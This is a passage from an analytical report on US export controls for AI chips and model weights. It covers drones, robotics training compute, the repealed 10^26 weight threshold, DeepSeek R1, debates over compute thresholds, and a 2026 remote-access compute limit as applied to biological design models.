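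The agency belongs to one side in the war, and a module in the wreckage does not show how well the weapon recognised its targets. But the agency published photographs, and Nvidia did not deny that the modules were its own. The company called them consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. It said they were not available in Russia and that it would cut off any distributor that broke export controls.

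3A090 did not apply to these modules, because Orin's TPP is below every threshold in the table. A different set of rules already prohibited the sale. Since February 2022, BIS has required a licence to export almost anything on its control list to Russia, including items in the lowest classes, and it normally refuses applications. These rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to the retailer Waveshare's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* page, Nvidia also forbids sales of Thor to Russia and Belarus.

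The modules reached Russian weapons despite a near-total ban, so a lower threshold would not have stopped them. These computers are hard to control because they are small, cheap and widely available, and each weapon needs only one. A hundred smuggled Orins may be enough for a hundred drones, whereas a hundred H100s make up one small training cluster.

The ban may still have raised the price of these modules and limited the number Russia can get. According to the agency, Ukrainska Pravda reports, Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components with its own. If that is right, the supply of such modules does matter, but investigating distributors can do more to restrict it than setting a limit on chip speed.

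### What it takes to train a robot

Data-centre chips train the models that these computers run. Few developers disclose how much computing this training takes, but two have done so in some detail. Training OpenVLA, a 2024 model from Stanford and other institutions, took 64 A100s running for 14 days. Nvidia reported about 50,000 H100 hours for GR00T N1, its 2025 model for humanoid robots. The table's estimates for both models assume that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

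| Model | Chip-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 21,500 (A100) | about 1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| GR00T N1 | about 50,000 (H100) | about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million (H800) | about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million (H100) | about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Training GR00T N1 took about a fiftieth of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, and training OpenVLA took less than a three-hundredth. A thousand H20s could train GR00T N1 in about two weeks at the same efficiency, and Chinese companies already had far more H20s than that in early 2025. The thresholds are not a serious obstacle to training a model of this size.

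These figures leave out the training of the models that the developers started from. OpenVLA was built on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. That training took about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations by the usual formula, eight times as many as the robot training. Meta had published the weights, so OpenVLA's developers did not have to do this training themselves, and a developer in China would not have to either.

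Simulation can need even less computing power. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground in 20 minutes on a single workstation graphics card, which simulated thousands of copies of the robot at once. A simulator that has to produce realistic camera images needs circuits for tracing rays of light. Gaming cards have these circuits, but the A100 and H100 do not, and Nvidia's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, does not support those two chips.

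Some robotics work does need a lot of computing. Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video of what might happen next in a scene, and developers use them to produce training material for robots and cars. Nvidia trained the first versions on a cluster of 10,000 H100s over three months. That is up to 22 million chip-hours, several times the total for DeepSeek-V3. Matching it in the same period would take about 67,000 H20s.

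Driving is similar. Tesla told shareholders that it had finished a cluster of about 50,000 H100s in late 2024 to train its driving software, which runs in the car on a small chip that Tesla designed. XPeng said in 2025 that it was training a driving model with 72 billion weights, far too large to run in a car, and using it to train a smaller one that fits. This technique, called distillation, lets a small onboard model benefit from a data centre's computing power. A limit on data-centre chips can therefore reduce the quality of a vehicle's software even if the chip in the vehicle is unrestricted.

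### Data or computing?

Language models learn from text that people have already written. No comparable store of robot movements exists, so companies have to record them, usually by having people steer robots by hand. Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of such recordings. One person working full time could produce that much in about five years, but would need more than half a million years to read aloud the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3.

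Experiments suggest that the variety of a robot's training data matters more than the quantity. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and found that robots performed better in new places when the recordings covered more rooms and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. On two tasks, four people collected enough data in an afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time in new rooms. Faster chips do little for a laboratory that lacks such varied recordings.

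American chip controls do not restrict the collection of data on robot movements, and China may be well placed to collect it. The Shanghai company AgiBot has published more than a million recorded movements from about 100 robots, and China has many factories where more could be recorded.

Computing can replace some of the recording. For GR00T N1, Nvidia turned 88 hours of its own recordings into 827 hours of generated video. This took about 105,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's L40s, roughly 127 for each hour of video and more than twice the number used to train the model. A developer with few chips would have to pay people to record more instead.

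The balance may also shift as recordings accumulate. In late 2025 the American start-up Generalist reported training on 270,000 hours of robot data. Its models with 1 billion weights stopped improving as it added data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. The company has an interest in promoting its data, but the result is consistent with experience of language models, where more data helps only with a larger model and more computing to train it.

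Robots that handle objects currently seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. For cars, computing power is more likely to be the tighter limit, because millions of vehicles already send back video that developers must process. The H100 is poorly suited to running inside a robot but well suited to training one, so it is wrong to claim that AI chips are useless for robotics. It is much more defensible to say that a rival can build and train many capable robots without any chip above the thresholds.

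### The named battlefield uses

BIS justified its 2023 rule with a list of advanced warfare applications. These differ greatly in how much computing they need and where it takes place. The table sorts them roughly, and secret programmes may work differently.

| Use named by BIS | Likely computing | Effect of limits on data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic target recognition | Small image models, often on board | Small |
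| Autopiloting | Conventional control software or small models on board | Small |
| Guidance of hypersonic craft | Conventional control software on board | Small |
| Missile fusion | Probably the combining of sensor data, on board | Small |
| Unmanned combat systems | Small models on board, perhaps trained with large ones | Moderate |
| Battlefield awareness and decisions | Large models in data centres, with many data feeds | Larger |
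| Multidomain operations | Large models for planning across land, sea, air, space and networks | Larger |
| Cyber attacks | Large models that write and test software | Largest |

According to the 1995 study for the Commerce Department, developing target recognition took a machine of at least 20,000 MTOPS, which was then a supercomputer. Thor's ordinary 32-bit circuits alone reach about 5 million MTOPS. Training also takes little compute. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, takes about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to train, a millionth of DeepSeek-V3's total, and a single H20 could do it in a day. A military system has to cope with camouflage, bad weather and decoys, but that mostly requires better pictures rather than more computing power.

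Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) generalise this argument in *Mind the Gap*, which is about surveillance and target selection rather than robots. In their view, AI systems contain no special hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. They write that systems differ in "what they learn (i.e., data), rather than how they learn". They add that limits based on training compute miss small models built for one military purpose, which can outperform a large general model at their task. Their examples include Lavender and Gospel, which are not general-purpose models and which Israel has used to select targets in Gaza. They propose controlling exports of data of military value and removing personal information from the training data of commercial models.

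The argument is convincing for target recognition, where a few thousand good pictures of the right vehicles may help more than another thousand chips. It is weaker for cyber attacks and staff planning, which depend on the general ability of large models, and that ability has risen with computing power. Controlling data would also be harder than the proposal suggests, because data are as easy to copy as software and an army can photograph its opponent's tanks without a licence.

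## The model-weight rule: training compute, language skill and scientific reasoning

A rival that wants a large model for cyber attacks or staff planning could use a stolen copy of an American company's weights, which fits on a few hard drives, instead of training its own. In January 2025 BIS tried to prevent this by putting the weights of the most advanced models on its control list, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It used training compute to decide which models to control.

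### The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) adds a new entry, ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of any unpublished model whose developer used 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is about 30 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and 2.6 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have taken four years to reach it.

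BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they became available. It set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations partly because it thought a lower one would be ineffective, since companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers had similar models. Government experts also expected models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations to make weapons development and cyber attacks significantly easier.

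BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their designs and code, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Because anyone who obtained leaked weights could remove the model's safeguards and keep using it forever, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most of the world. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could store weights abroad without a licence if they met security conditions, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained on controlled chips.

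The rule did not restrict access to models over the internet, so a customer abroad could still send questions to a model whose weights he could not legally receive.

### Published weights

BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups use them to study AI safety and defences against cyber attacks, and small companies have built translation programs on them.

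Developers could also train a published model further without making it subject to the controls, using up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> additional operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

Another exemption covered closed models less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The note to the entry excluded a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it takes to train a model as capable as the best published one, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard sets of test questions or tasks). This works only if capability rises with training compute. If someone finds a way to train an excellent open model with fewer operations, the number needed to match it falls. Read literally, the note would then exempt fewer closed models, although the open model had made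 controlling them less useful.

### Suspension and repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American allies and partners.

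The protests were mainly about chips. For most countries outside the group of allies, the rule capped ordinary chip licences at a total TPP of 790 million through 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Companies with approved data centres could get more, but BIS meant to keep their clusters about a year behind the largest. The control on weights was a small part of this system and was suspended with the rest, so its suspension is not evidence that anyone had tested the proxy and found it inadequate.

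The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO considered whether the suspension had followed the proper procedure. GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirms. In its summary of the repeal, BIS gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

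### Does ability come as one quantity?

A single threshold makes most sense if models with more general ability are also better at the dangerous things, so that one scale can rank them. Psychologists have long studied a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test scores.

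Researchers can do the same analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. In the simplest case, every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, and the share of the variation that the sum captures is:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.875, the share is 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90 per cent. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would be 20 per cent.

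*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a share of 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. It also cites a larger 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, draws on a collection of 39 benchmarks, restricted to those created since 2023.

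| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from a set of 39 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares differ partly because they come from different benchmarks. Epoch AI's collection includes games and tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. In a separate comparison, it finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. A model that is good at programming is therefore usually good at mathematics too.

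Some of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. An analysis of models from several years will likewise find that newer models are better at everything, even if developers had to work on each ability separately. Krakauer therefore also looked at models from shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The share was 92 per cent for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80 per cent for seven released in the following months. It fell to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

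The last figure is weak evidence that general ability has split into separate abilities, because it comes from only four models. With so few models, even four unrelated tests would on average give a share of more than half. The 92 per cent figure is harder to explain by chance.

### What one factor leaves out

Epoch AI's analysis also found a second, much smaller factor, which was only borderline significant. It separates tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools, such as office work in a simulated company, from understanding video and doing very hard mathematics. The models that lean most towards the first group of tasks are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and those that lean most towards the second are all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long tasks, so the pattern probably reflects the company's choices.

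Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, performance on all tasks depends on one underlying ability, which a developer can only raise or fail to raise. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent one.

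In the deep world, a government that uses a threshold to limit a rival's training compute limits all of its models' abilities at once, including the dangerous ones. In the contingent world, a rival with little compute can spend it on the one ability it wants and neglect the rest. For example, an army could train a model to hack without training it to write good poetry.

The common factor also covers only what the benchmarks test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* finds that all ten of its benchmarks correlate strongly with the factor, and treats this as a weakness because many of them seem to measure the same thing. Most of the well-known benchmarks consist of written questions with written answers, so their agreement shows little about how well a model sees or how much it helps someone in a laboratory.

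### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Even if one scale could rank all models, training compute might not predict well where a model falls on it. DeepSeek provided a good test of this when it released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. R1 and V3 have the same base model, so they share nearly all of their training compute.

DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which it produced from the base by reinforcement learning alone, with 16 attempts at each problem. The training method compared the score of each attempt with the others in its group:

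advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds now and then, and producing one requires the compute-heavy part of the training.

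R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during this training. Its answers grew much longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on more readable examples and applied reinforcement learning again.

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that all of this took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours. The total is about 5 per cent of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek had used for V3.

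The table compares the models' scores in DeepSeek's own tests, in per cent.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge in 57 subjects) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

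V3 already produced fluent text. R1 used 5 per cent more chip time and scored twice as high on AIME, but its scores for general knowledge and following instructions were nearly the same as V3's. Models trained with almost equal compute can therefore have similar language skill but differ in reasoning.

The effect is smaller in science than in mathematics. R1 made 67 per cent fewer errors than V3 on AIME but only 30 per cent fewer on GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry require a lot of knowledge as well as reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems, but a gap of 40 points is too large to be due to chance. If anything, the comparison understates the effect of the extra training, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 on answers from an early version of R1.

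4E091 would have covered neither model. DeepSeek had published the weights of both, and their training compute was about a thirtieth of the threshold. Yet R1 matched o1, then OpenAI's best released model, on AIME and came within about four points of it on GPQA. Even if the chips had worked as efficiently as they did during V3's main run, the 147,000 chip-hours of extra training would come to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a hundredth of BIS's allowance for published models.

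### Longer reasoning and distillation

R1's advantage over V3 depends partly on its long chains of reasoning, which take more computing power at inference. Developers can raise scores further by using still more inference compute, without changing the weights. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 71.0 to 86.7 per cent. A threshold on training compute does not account for such gains. However, generating 64 answers takes 64 times as much inference, which export controls on chips can still make expensive.

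DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models, as XPeng did with its driving model. It had R1 produce about 600,000 worked examples of reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and used them to fine-tune published models from Alibaba and Meta. A fine-tuned Alibaba model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on AIME and 62.1 per cent on GPQA, beating V3 on both. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size, it scored 47.0 and 55.0 per cent.

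The fine-tuning itself takes little computing power. If the examples average 5,000 tokens and the developer goes through them twice, the usual formula gives:

6 × 32 billion × 800,000 × 5,000 × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. An even smaller distilled model, with 7 billion weights, scored 55.5 per cent on AIME, above V3's 39.2, but only 49.1 per cent on GPQA, ten points below V3. It had learned the larger model's way of working through a problem, but apparently not its knowledge of science. Compute may therefore be a better proxy for scientific knowledge, which takes a large model and a lot of text to acquire, than for reasoning skill.

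Distillation also makes it harder to define training compute. BIS excluded the "collection and curation" of training data from its count, and it is unclear whether that exclusion would have covered the operations a teacher model uses to write examples. The European Union's AI Act counts the operations used to produce such synthetic data. Under either definition, a company abroad could collect a closed model's answers over the internet and train on them without holding the weights. Developers can make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning from users, as OpenAI did with o1.

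### Uneven abilities in late 2026

V3's weakness in mathematics was typical of language models at the time, but written science and mathematics are now among the strengths of leading models. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. AI has also contributed to a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

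They are weaker at other tasks, including some that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four attempts each, and the average for the same five models was 86 per cent.

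If a model got 97 per cent of its answers right and its errors fell at random, it would get sixteen right in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular prompts, which suggests specific weaknesses, many of them visual. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, although only 58 per cent of the prompts contained an image. Longer reasoning, which raised R1's scores in mathematics, also helped much less with images than with text.

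These results make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered the main version of each prompt correctly 91 per cent of the time, less often than the best models did on a single attempt. The study did not measure whether people are more consistent than models when they repeat a task. Still, a weapon that acts on camera images without human review needs reliable vision more than advanced mathematics, and its developer would learn little about visual reliability from a language model's training compute.

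Answering questions about laboratory work is also different from helping someone do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some safety filters switched off, and the other half could use only the internet. Earlier tests had found that such models outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory procedures.

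The models made no significant difference to the main result. Of the participants with access to them, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. But those with access got further on average and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

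Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least for models from mid-2025. It does not show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, or how much they would help trained scientists in a government programme.

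### The case for a first filter

In their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should examine more closely. It rises with ability and risk, developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help verify it. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should use it to find models that may be dangerous and then test them, but that compute alone should not determine what a developer must do about the risk.

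*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, makes a similar argument. It adds that a high threshold spares small companies and universities, because only a few developers can afford such large training runs. A benchmark cannot replace the threshold before training, because there is no model to test yet.

An early warning is useful because new abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> training operations. Critics reply that such jumps often come from the way researchers score the test. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 3 to 59 per cent (0.5<sup>5</sup> and 0.9<sup>5</sup>),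 which looks much more abrupt. The institute accepts that scoring may explain some jumps but points out that users usually need the whole answer. Similarly, some cyber attacks succeed only if every step works.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticised the approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Her examples of small models that outperform much larger ones include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which she compares with Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train. Better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning all improve models in ways that training compute does not fully reflect. Hooker recommends thresholds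 that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

The Institute for Law and AI cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held after BIS published its rule, a developer in November 2026 could match the performance of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in early 2025 using fewer than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Unlike the threshold on chip speed, which tightens as chips improve, a fixed threshold on training compute loosens as algorithms improve, because more models with the same abilities fall below it.

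Hooker is right that a fixed threshold goes out of date, and the release of R1 confirmed this within a week of the rule's publication. The objection is weaker against the proposal to use a threshold as a first filter, because its supporters also want regulators to update the number. The filter can still give regulators time to prepare if new abilities usually appear first in the largest models. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1 came out, and a regulator could have used those months to test it and prepare defences.

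Crossing BIS's threshold had more serious consequences than crossing the EU's. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations has to notify the authorities and assess the model's risks. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has done some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Under 4E091, a model that passed the threshold faced a presumption of denial for export to most of the world, whether or not tests had shown it to be dangerous. A model just below the threshold needed no licence under the entry, even if tests had shown it to be dangerous. BIS exempted closed models that were no more capable than published ones, but it had no test to catch a dangerous model trained with little compute.

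## Biological design models: small training runs under a limit on total computing power

The rule that repealed the control on model weights in November 2026 also introduced a limit on total computing power. An exporter now needs a licence to send chips covered by 3A090 to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. The limit is low enough to hinder a Chinese developer renting hardware to train a leading language model. But models that predict or design proteins and genomes usually take much less computing power to train, and some could help in making biological weapons.

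### From single chips to totals

The thresholds for single chips did not restrict renting, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat computing power supplied over a network as an export. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. According to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to prevent companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments.

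When a company rents computing power, the number of chips matters more than the type, because nearly all the chips in these data centres are already above the 3A090 thresholds. A tenant can train a large language model with ten thousand H100s but not with one. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is restricting computing power at a level that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". It describes the control as a logical extension of the existing licence requirement for shipping these chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in any country.

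Officials review applications case by case. Data centres that already supplied more than the limit to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the data centre may find hard to check.

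The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule had effects within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. These reports are partly second-hand, and they do not separate the effect of the computing limit from that of the new country licences.

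### What fits under the limit

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak, they perform 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations per second. Over 90 days, that adds up to:

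3 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

At this rate, a tenant could match the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 127 days. Scaling from DeepSeek's actual run, which took 54 days on 2,048 chips, gives a slightly longer estimate of 146 days. Llama 3.1 405B would take four years, and a model at the old threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models on rented chips, but not to training one like V3.

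A tenant who uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can do twice as many operations per second at the same TPP, or 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>. In theory this halves the time for any training run that can use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, but the gain is smaller in practice. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic at 8 bits. If the training took the estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, each chip averaged only about 345 trillion per second, which is 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak and 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

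Newer chips have the opposite effect. A B300's TPP of 56,000 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so only about 214 of them fit under the limit. Their combined 16-bit speed is around 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, more than a third below that of the 760 H100s, so a tenant who needs 16-bit arithmetic gets more of it from the older chip.

The limit also leaves several ways to obtain more computing power:

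- It restricts speed rather than the total number of operations, so a patient tenant can train for as long as it likes.
- It applies to one data centre, or to several that operate as a single networked system, which Morrison Foerster calls a key issue for companies to comment on. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated operators.
- It covers only chips in 3A090. A data centre that uses nothing but H20s stays outside the rule regardless of its size.
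- It does not apply to chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

Splitting a large language model's training among unrelated data centres would slow it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would not slow down a developer training several small models, who could train each one at a separate site.

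### What biological models do

Proteins are chains of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins together with the DNA, drugs or other molecules attached to them. ESM3, a 2024 model from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale, learned by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, structures and descriptions of function, and it can propose new proteins. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc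 Institute in California, trained on the genomes of a wide range of organisms to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. It tends to give harmful mutations a lower probability, so doctors could use such a model to judge whether a patient's mutation is likely to cause disease.

These models can do their tasks with relatively little computing, partly because the tasks are narrow. DeepSeek-V3 chooses among about 129,000 tokens at each step, while a protein model chooses among 20 amino acids and a DNA model among four letters. A biological model also does not have to learn grammar, history or programming.

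Evolution supplies much of the information as well. Suppose two amino acids are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. A program can detect this by comparing versions of the protein from many species. AlphaFold 3 looks up these versions in a database each time it makes a prediction, so it does not have to store them all in its weights.

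Developers can also build knowledge of the problem into a model's design. AlphaFold 3 keeps a record for every pair of units in a molecule and checks these records against each other in groups of three, since the distances between any three units must form a possible triangle. For a stretch of 384 units, it works with about 147,000 pairs and 57 million groups of three. This takes a lot of arithmetic for each weight, but the model has only a few hundred million weights.

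A general language model has none of these advantages. It can explain how proteins fold and summarise the research, but it usually predicts the positions of atoms poorly, because text contains few examples of them and the model's design has no special way of handling distances.

### How much computing they take

AlphaFold 3 trained on 256 A100s for about 20 days. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so if the chips ran at 40 per cent of that peak, training took about 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula, which counts six operations per weight for each letter, gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

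The table includes two other models. AlphaGenome, a 2025 model from Google DeepMind, predicts how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. The company said that training a single version took four hours and half the computing used for its predecessor, which implies roughly 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The released model combines what many versions learned, so the whole project took more computing. xTrimoPGLM is a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University. The last column gives the training time for a tenant whose computing power is at the limit and who achieves 40 per cent of peak performance.

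| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, single version | Gene activity | about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 11 minutes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structures | about 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 days |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 23 days |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 41 days |
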